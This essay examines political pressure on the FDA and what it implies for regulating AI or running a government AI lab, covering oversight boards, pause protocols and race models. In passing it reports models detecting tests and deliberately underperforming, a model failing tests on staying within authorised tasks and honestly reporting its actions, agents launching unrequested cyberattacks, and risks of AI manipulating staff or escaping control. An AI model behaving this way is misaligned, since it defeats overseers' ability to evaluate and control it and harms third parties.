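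Safeguards protect less consistently against unjustified refusals than against unjustified approvals. The law requires substantial evidence before the FDA can approve a drug, but an official who wants to refuse can always ask for another study. Companies can appeal a refusal in court, though most patients can't, and a company that needs the agency's goodwill for future products may prefer not to. Published rules and public votes protect against both kinds of error. For example, it is harder for officials to demand a new kind of trial if the agency has already said in writing that the old kind is enough.

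The advisory system has also weakened. Makary called advisory committees "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive", and the FDA removed warnings from some hormone treatments without convening one. Blum and Rubin complain that the agency has replaced vetted experts with hastily assembled panels.

### The Senate and the empty chair

Trump chose Heidi Overton to replace Makary. At a Senate hearing on 24 September, Overton promised to "follow the law" on important decisions (Gardner, 2026, *FDA nominee Overton parries vaccine questions at Senate hearing*), but she declined to say that the president could be wrong (Russo, 2026, *Trump's FDA pick Heidi Overton calls vaccines, mifepristone safe and effective*). Senators learned little from that answer about how a commissioner would handle a call like the ones Hahn received in 2020, which is what they most needed to find out.

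The White House withdrew Overton's nomination to lead the FDA in November. Gardner (2026), in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, attributes the withdrawal to Senate support lost over vaccines, an abortion drug and flavoured vapes. The Senate had used its confirmation power, but over political subjects, so that power let senators press the agency as well as protect it. The withdrawal also left the FDA without a confirmed head.

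### Should voters be able to overrule reviewers?

Administration officials say they are fixing an agency that had become slow and ignored evidence. "We've got to try new things," Makary said when he announced the first vouchers, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026). The health department says the voucher programme brings patients effective treatments sooner, and the FDA treats domestic drug-making as a matter of national security. A White House spokesman told Fortune that the Biden administration had cracked down on flavoured vapes despite evidence that they help adults quit smoking, and that the FDA was correcting its missteps.

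The demand for loyalty has a democratic argument behind it. Voters elect the president, the president chooses the health secretary, and Congress gave the power to approve drugs to the secretary. If career reviewers always had the last word, people who thought the FDA too cautious could not change it by voting. Reviewers also have interests of their own, including the fear of blame that Miller described. Some of their decisions depend partly on values, such as how many useless drugs to accept for each good one, and nobody elected the FDA's statisticians to make that choice. In the 1980s, for example, Vice President Bush, an elected politician, pressed a cautious FDA for faster approvals on behalf of dying patients.

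But voters also elect Congress, and Congress wrote the requirement for substantial evidence. An administration that works around the statute overrides one elected branch in the name of another. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, made this complaint in February 2026, objecting that Congress had never approved the vouchers and that the FDA had not answered Congress's questions (Office of Rep. Auchincloss (2026)). Elected leaders can decide how much proof to require, but an election can't settle whether a drug works. In practice the two questions overlap. With the Glas vapes, the FDA changed how much benefit it required and judged the product in the same memo.

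Hahn suggested making the FDA independent of the health department. Janet Krommes, of the medical group Doctors for America, told the June hearing that the country needed a "fiercely independent" FDA. Independence, however, protects whoever holds the office. A commissioner with a fixed term could have refused the White House on vapes in May 2026 and also gone on awarding vouchers.

A compromise is to let elected leaders overrule reviewers, but only in writing and under their own names. The presidential waiver of soldiers' consent works this way, and Walensky came close in 2021 when she openly overruled the CDC's advisers on boosters. Voters can then judge the politician as well as the agency. This approach requires a proper record, though, and people familiar with Makary's habits told Perrone that he did not use a government email account for business. It also won't stop a politician who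 doesn't mind being seen to overrule reviewers. The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported Trump's rebuke on 5 May when the FDA authorized the vapes.

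## How far the record of regulators applies to a public AI lab

In 2026, American politicians on the left and right proposed that the government take a stake in the companies building the most capable AI models, and some writers wanted it to take them over completely. In most of the drug cases, an agency judged products that someone else made, so they are a useful guide to AI regulation where AI resembles a drug. A public AI lab would build the models itself, so the more useful cases for it are those in which the government was also the maker or user of the product.

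### Part ownership, regulation and a state lab

In June Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. A national fund would hold the shares and pay money directly to Americans. The government's votes and board seats would let it "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would also make companies split off their other businesses, but described it as unlikely to become law.

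President Trump floated a similar idea the same week, telling reporters on 5 June, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the government might take direct stakes in the same three companies. By October Trump was still saying only that he "might" do it, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

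The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Many readers took this as a call for a bailout. Three days later, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

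It is unclear whether that law stretches so far. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a president might use it to reserve the necessary computing power for a government project. That would stop private companies from training frontier models, even if the government did not formally seize the companies. Lawyers could contest even this use of the law, especially if Congress had not approved it.

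Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, opposes all of these plans. The institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and which uses of AI to support. The FDA's priority vouchers give this worry some support, since staff rushed to vet two companies' vouchers in time for a White House announcement about the companies' prices. Thierer would rather have broad taxes and general regulations, but the vouchers came from a regulator, so his alternative would face political pressure too.

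The proposals would give the government very different roles.

| Arrangement | Who builds the models | Who judges their safety | Closest drug case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Companies | A public agency | An ordinary FDA licence |
| Part ownership | Companies, with the government on their boards | The boards, and any regulator | Operation Warp Speed, which paid for vaccines that the FDA then reviewed |
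| Public AI lab | The government | The government | Sputnik V |

Part ownership would give the government a financial reason to hurry. Under Sanders's plan, payments to Americans would depend on the companies' success, so a regulator that held back a dangerous model could cost voters money. The same conflict arose in July, when OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake (Abdullahi, 2026). In 2020, some officials responsible for Warp Speed also questioned the FDA's safety rule. The FDA held out, but it was a separate agency with a written rule.

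### An FDA for AI

A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so the company has a strong reason to obey the agency. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with technology companies, which often treat fines as a budget item. Several politicians, researchers and company heads have therefore called for an agency that would approve AI models before release.

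Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked in *An FDA for AI?* whether the FDA's method would transfer to AI. Carpenter is a political scientist who studied the FDA's reputation and deadlines. The two argue that the method works for drugs because the regulator can tell what the product is, see that the company is testing it, and estimate the chance of familiar harms such as liver damage.

Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. A developer or a customer can retrain a model or connect it to new software, and nobody has a clear rule for when it becomes a different product. Experts can't put probabilities on many possible harms, and may not have imagined some of them. Testers who try to provoke a model into bad behaviour mostly look for the failures they expect. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which assumed too small a fall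 in house prices.

Approval might eventually work for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and AI regulators could learn from lighter rules first, such as requirements to report accidents. But the drug system is also weaker than its admirers think. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 promises to run follow-up studies.

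In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) was more hopeful and proposed a detailed scheme based mainly on how American aviation officials certify new aircraft. It would cover any model that a company planned to train with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The company would need permission before training began and would have to show that the model would be hard to steal. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. Afterwards, the regulator would check the results, state how the company could use the model, and keep the power to order a recall.

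Salvador's scheme would set the requirements before anyone knew the final results, as the FDA did with COVID-19 vaccines. One obstacle is that a company could secretly use an unapproved model internally. It would also be hard to write a complete list of requirements, design experiments that really test them, choose which models to cover, and avoid slowing American companies too much. The amount of computation does not reliably show how dangerous a model is, because methods improve quickly. Salvador notes that a small model from late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which was 40 times larger.

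Both works date from 2024, before any model had reached Salvador's threshold. President Biden's order requiring companies to report safety tests was still in force then, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. By July 2026 the Cato Institute was complaining that a newer White House order had created something like an FDA for AI without published standards. The government had kept Anthropic's Claude Fable from the public for weeks, and OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Outsiders did not know what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. When the White House objected to Hahn's guidance in 2020, he could point to the written text. Officials who review AI models under unpublished standards can't do that, whether the White House pushes them to approve a model or to hold it back.

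### Where a model differs from a vaccine

A vaccine trial measures cases of one disease, but a general AI model has thousands of uses and no single outcome to measure. A lab can still run a controlled trial on a narrow question, for example by giving half of a group of amateurs access to a model and comparing how well each half performs a risky laboratory task. It can't use such a trial to test whether a model will escape human control, because it could not safely wait for the result.

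A clean test result is less reassuring for a model than for a vaccine. Suppose testers try a model 10,000 times and it never does anything dangerous. The true rate of dangerous behavior could still be as high as three in 10,000. If people then use the model 100 million times a day, it could do 30,000 dangerous things every day. A vaccine with the same test result, given once to 100 million people, could injure at most 30,000 of them in total.

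AI tests are cheap enough that a lab could run a million of them, which a vaccine maker couldn't do. But Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can detect when they are being tested, and may deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. More tests won't help if the model behaves differently when it isn't being tested.

A mistake may also be harder to undo. Cutter's distributors heard of the recall within hours, although many children had already received the vaccine. A lab that keeps a model on its own computers can switch it off just as quickly, as the weeks without Claude Fable showed. But if a foreign state steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, nobody can recall the copies. A failed drug just sits on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, but a model can be stolen before any approval, during training or while the lab uses it internally.

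These differences would affect any regulator, and a public AI lab would add two more. It would judge its own work, so it would not need anyone's permission to sell, and a fine would only move money from one part of the government to another. It would also keep much of its work secret. Outside experts could not debate the evidence in public, and foreign regulators could not ask for the files the way Brazil's regulator did with Sputnik V. People harmed by a decision might never learn of it, a problem Judge Ginsburg saw with the Gulf War waivers.

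Sputnik V is the closest case to a public AI lab, because the Russian state judged its own vaccine. The Gulf War waivers come next, because the Pentagon and the FDA answered to the same president. Cutter's polio vaccine best matches the technical problem of finding a rare fault that can harm people who never used the product. The AIDS drugs fit least well, because patients with a fatal disease chose to take them and bore most of the risk, whereas a public AI lab would impose risks on people who had no say.

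### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance about how to run a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at every mental task. The report takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. It proposes seven safety features, most of which have a rough counterpart in the drug cases.

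| Feature | What it would do | Nearest drug case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Staff report dangers, and a panel settles disputes | Eddy's warning about Cutter, 1954 | Failed: her superiors licensed Cutter anyway |
| Pause protocols | Staff can halt training, and restarting needs approval | Hydroxychloroquine, 2020 | Held: the FDA revoked its authorization after 11 weeks |
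| Board oversight | Outside experts must approve each stage | The advisers' vote on Aduhelm, 2020 | Failed: the FDA could ignore it |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams check the work and estimate the risk | Polio vaccine records, 1955 | Failed: officials did not see the records of rejected lots |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts who don't build the models track rivals and plan for crises | Swine flu forecasts, 1976 | Failed: officials never revised the odds |
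| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that states keep an AI treaty | Brazil's inspection of Russian factories, 2021 | Held: Brazil refused the vaccine |
| Limits on automated research | The board caps how far AI may speed up the project | Deadlines for FDA reviews | Disputed: hurried reviews may have missed harms |

The board matters most because Congress would give it the legal power to approve or forbid training a larger model or using a new one inside the project. Its members would be civilians with expertise in AI risk. Before each stage, the technical staff would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and the board would need more than a simple majority to let them continue.

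The voting rule would also change how many people a president had to win over. The FDA's voucher approvals needed only one willing signer. On a five-member board that needs four votes to approve a model, two refusals would be enough to stop it. If each of five people independently has an even chance of giving in to pressure, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will sign, but a 19 per cent chance that at least four will vote yes.

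A president who chose all five members for their loyalty would remove most of that protection. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the rules for the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The Senate must confirm its members, who must be respected experts, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. That board can only make recommendations, though, so a president would have more to gain from controlling a board whose decisions were binding.

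The board might also have to refuse often. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody may be able to write a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before training it, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. The project's supporters would then press Congress to add an exception like the one that lets a president waive soldiers' consent on grounds of national security. A president could then overrule the board with a signature, though having to sign can still be a restraint. It may have kept Biden from compelling troops to take an unlicensed COVID-19 vaccine.

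The pause protocols would let even a junior technician stop a training run. One designated person would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The technician would then have to justify the pause, perhaps within the hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. If lower levels could not settle the matter, only the board could decide to resume. The president could also order a halt.

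The drug cases support making the project easier to pause than to restart, since the FDA revoked the hydroxychloroquine authorization far more easily than it can withdraw an accelerated approval. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that the project decide in advance which model abilities should trigger a pause. Officials set no such threshold for the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, which stopped only after the vaccine had done harm. Making pauses easy makes false alarms and sabotage more likely, so longer pauses would need senior approval.

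The dissent channel would have to resolve disagreements as well as record them. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model, where a panel of three, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. Objectors can appeal, and a surrogate can speak for those who want to stay anonymous. If such a panel had existed in 1954, Eddy's superiors could not have settled her objection by themselves, and the panel might have ordered more tests on Cutter's vaccine.

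A panel would have helped Gruber and Krause less in 2021, because the FDA granted the licence only 35 days after their leaders took the review away from them. To make a difference, a panel would need to decide within days, and the disputed step would have to wait until it did. Staff would also need protection from retaliation. The law on whistleblowers at government contractors covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

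The limits on automated research have the weakest parallel in the record of regulators. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made the project 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check its work. Drug reviewers under a deadline faced a mild version of this problem, and the harm from it is disputed.

### Would it help to remove the profit motive?

Supporters of public ownership can reply that a government lab would at least not need to sell anything. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the two companies began as safer alternatives to companies like Google, but market incentives turned them into corporations that protect their investors' interests. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could set one threshold for pausing, with no rival American company to undercut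 it.

The drug cases partly support this reply. Profit gave companies a reason to discard failed lots of polio vaccine without telling the government, and to put off trials that might end a drug's sales. A lab with no product to sell would not have those reasons.

But much of the pressure in emergencies came from governments that had nothing to sell, and companies sometimes resisted it. Swine flu vaccine manufacturers feared lawsuits in 1976, and the companies that pledged in 2020 to wait for proper trials feared losing customers. A public AI lab would have much less to fear from lawsuits or lost customers. Governments can also have a sales motive, as Russia's did when its sovereign wealth fund paid for Sputnik V and sold it abroad.

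The other half of the reply is that a public lab would answer to Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the law already requires the defence secretary to send Congress the findings of the department's internal watchdog twice a year, with a public version that leaves out secrets. Congress's auditors also examined Operation Warp Speed. Few of these overseers understand AI, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a special inspector general with technical staff.

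Congress has mostly been slow, though. It tightened the law on soldiers' consent seven years after the Gulf War, and the House published the emails about hydroxychloroquine two years after the event. Congress has also pushed for faster reviews, as when it set deadlines for the FDA in 1992. Its most useful contribution was a specific law, passed before the anthrax dispute reached court, that Judge Sullivan could enforce. For a public AI lab, Congress would need to pass the law creating the board before training began. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that people probably could not regain control of an AI more powerful than themselves, so a law passed after the first accident might come too late.

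## Would race framing push a government AI lab to release too early?

A public AI lab's safety board would be hardest to defend when officials believed a rival state was about to overtake them. Many American politicians already describe AI as a race with China. This framing makes coming second seem like the main danger, which gives a team a reason to skip precautions.

### A race between two teams

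*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, meaning its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

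Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the second team can win by choosing a level just below 0.5. Its AI would then work about half the time, giving it an expected payoff of about 0.5. If it let the leader win, its expected payoff would be only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. So the second team cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead.

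The teams stop cutting safety when the leader's safety level reaches 0.2. To win, the second team would have to drop to 0.1, and it values a 10 per cent chance of its own success no more than a 20 per cent chance of the leader's. The leader therefore wins, with an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

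| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

A lead of 1 equals the most a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If the leader is far enough ahead, it can take full precautions, and the second team has nothing to gain by racing. But if race framing doubles the enmity between teams, the leader needs twice the lead to stay equally safe.

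Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both, because a team that knows it is barely ahead has a reason to skimp on safety. A public lab could not rely on ignorance to prevent a disaster, since it would know its own progress and its government's spies would try to estimate the rival's.

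These percentages depend on the model's assumptions. The model has one round and no regulator, and nobody can measure the enmity between Washington and Beijing. It is more useful for judging whether each factor raises or lowers the danger than for estimating how large the danger is.

### Why a public lab might rush

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged America to beat China in a "sprint to superintelligence". That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) notes that the commission was repeating Aschenbrenner's point. The commission proposed long contracts with companies, so it was not clearly calling for a public AI lab. Still, the head of any programme that Congress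 had funded to finish first would struggle to justify a deliberate delay.

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy memo on 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its makers and users intend. The published memo contains no estimate of either risk.

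Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the blockers the department must eliminate. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" has authority to waive any requirement not in a statute. Project leaders must report each month on how fast they deploy AI, and the newest models must be in use within 30 days of public release. In a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth repeated that "speed wins", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

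The memo is weak evidence that the Pentagon wants a public AI lab, because it concerns models bought from companies and Hegseth preferred competition between small teams to central planning. It is better evidence of how the Pentagon would run one. The board could waive the lab's own testing rules but not those written by Congress. The 30-day target would also be riskier in a public lab, because companies normally test their models before release, whereas a lab inside the Pentagon would rely on its own department for those tests too.

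President Trump gave a similar answer on 13 September, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that Trump accepted a need for some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He said the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but also worried about losing America's edge.

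David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied to the companies that they could slow down on their own. At a public AI lab, the government would make that choice.

Trump and Hegseth both said that the United States was already leading and concluded that it must go fast to keep its lead. In the model, a lead is instead a reason to take more precautions. A long lead would therefore not automatically make a public lab careful.

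Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, considered a "US National Project", in which the government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control. They rated the risks of losing control of AI, war, and lasting authoritarian rule as high. They rated the risk of misuse as low, because a single project could keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands.

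Barnett and Scher also gave a high rating for loss of control to a "Light-Touch" world, in which private companies keep developing AI with little regulation. So their ratings, which are judgments rather than measurements, do not suggest that a public lab would be more likely than private ones to lose control of its models. They favour an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development, and they list as a research question how a national project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous.

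### Why it might not

American AI companies compete with one another as well as with China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single American project would compete only with China, the more distant rival.

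The table uses formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to estimate roughly how much this could help. It assumes that teams' capabilities fall between 0 and 2 and that every team knows the others' capabilities.

| Teams in the race | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 45% | 67% |
| Two | 23% | 42% |

Suppose four American companies and one Chinese company are racing with an enmity of 0.5. Merging the American companies would cut the chance of disaster from 45 to 23 per cent. But if the government promoted the merger to the public as a way to beat China, and enmity doubled, the chance would be 42 per cent, almost as high as without the merger. These figures leave out any extra lead the merged project might gain by pooling the companies' computers.

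Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) discusses whether a single project would lengthen the West's lead over China. With all the West's computing power, the project might move faster at first, which could give it time to pause at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might respond by centralising its own work and speeding up, or by trying to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the project. Even with a longer lead, politicians would find it harder to justify a pause if they had created the project to beat China.

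A merger might reduce domestic racing less than it seems to. Teams inside one project can still compete, regulation could restrain several companies without merging them, and competition sometimes rewards safety, as when companies look for faults in each other's models. Forethought's researchers concluded that the net effect of a merger on the race with China was unclear. They tentatively guessed that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they thought how good either arrangement was mattered more than the number of projects.

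Defence agencies can also be slow, and Hegseth complained in the memo that the department could not keep working with models "months or years old". These delays might give safety researchers time, but slow contracting and hiring do not make anyone test a model more carefully. A lab could wait a year for computers and then have a month for testing. Delays protect people when somebody uses them to look for faults, and Hegseth listed those delays among the barriers to remove.

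### Two races in which people waited

Russia's early registration of Sputnik V did not lead the FDA to loosen its requirements for COVID-19 vaccines, so a rival state's early approval does not by itself make a regulator lower its standards.

This is limited reassurance about AI, because the FDA had not made the vaccines it was judging and Americans had little to fear from coming second. A Russian vaccine that worked would have been good news for them, so enmity, in the model's terms, was low. Politicians who say that whoever wins AI wins everything are describing a race with very high enmity.

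The companies building frontier AI offer a closer comparison. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had reportedly planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool the following month. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the tasks users had authorised and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*).

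On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic governments to help them agree on limits, and the United States to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

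Amodei also treats China as a limit on how long a company can wait, but one that leaves room for some delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a full halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a one-year lead. The coverage of OpenAI's decision does not mention China.

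These delays show that people who believe they are in a race can still wait. But a public lab would lack some of what helps a company wait. Amodei says that when recruits joined Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then became more interested in the practice. A lab with no domestic rivals would not face this pressure. Amodei could also decide to wait without asking a politician, whereas the head of a public lab might have to persuade a president who had dismissed such warnings as "things that won't happen".

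The Trump administration has acted more cautiously than it talks. It kept Claude Fable from the public for weeks and has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei says it has also encouraged AI companies to let in outside evaluators. But when a government holds back a company's model, the company bears most of the cost and embarrassment. If the government held back its own model, it would have to admit that its project had gone wrong.

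### If the race is real

Some people who worry about AI safety also think losing the race would be a catastrophe. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead so they can shape the rules for AI, and that their task now is to avoid wasting a substantial lead in computing power. If an authoritarian state would otherwise build a powerful AI first, perhaps carelessly, a public lab might reduce the total danger by releasing a model before testing is finished.

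Whether that is right depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of disaster and how much it would raise the chance of being overtaken. Suppose a lab's model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and more work would cut that to 5 per cent. The rival's AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and enmity is 0.5, so the lab values a rival's safe AI half as much as its own. Releasing now is worth 0.90. Waiting is worth 0.95 if the lab still finishes first, but only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if the rival overtakes it. The lab should therefore wait unless the delay adds more than 10 percentage points to the chance of being overtaken. If officials think the rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, the threshold falls to about 5 points, so even they should accept a delay that adds less than that.

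The better choice therefore depends on the length of the lead. If the rival is at least six months behind, a six-week delay adds nothing to the chance of being overtaken. If the gap is equally likely to be anything from a day to a year, the same delay adds about 12 percentage points, enough to make releasing early the better choice in this example. Better measurement of how far Chinese models lag would help settle the question, as would knowing whether China could steal the American model's weights, because theft can erase a lead overnight.

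The value of a delay also depends on what a lab would do with the time. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study, whereas current models show many of them. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra support this, since they found specific faults before release. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, the optimistic premise that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If extra time would not reduce the danger, a short delay has little value, and the choice is whether to build the model at all.

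Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety testing costs about a thousandth as much as training a large model, or perhaps a hundredth once delay and complexity are included. A hundredth of a year is less than four days, so the race is a weak reason to skip tests. Fixing the problems they find can take much longer. Amodei would like "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, a delay that would use up the whole American lead unless China slowed down too.

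China might slow down even without an agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, a delay would shorten the American lead by less than the length of the delay. One could test this by checking whether Chinese progress slows after American companies delay a release.

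An agreement with China would allow a longer delay, but race framing makes one harder to reach. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, and Chinese state media have accused him of following a "cold war playbook", according to The News International. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the paper that China is reluctant to discuss either safety or export controls because American officials and companies link the two. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over AI risk, hopes that Chinese researchers facing the same problems will also see the need for caution.

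Someone in the government would have to estimate the lead, the risk and China's likely response. The people who most want a quick release have an incentive to understate the lead and the risk, just as the backers of a new drug have an incentive to be optimistic about whether it works. The separate geopolitics division that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would help, but only if its analysts revised their estimates as evidence came in.
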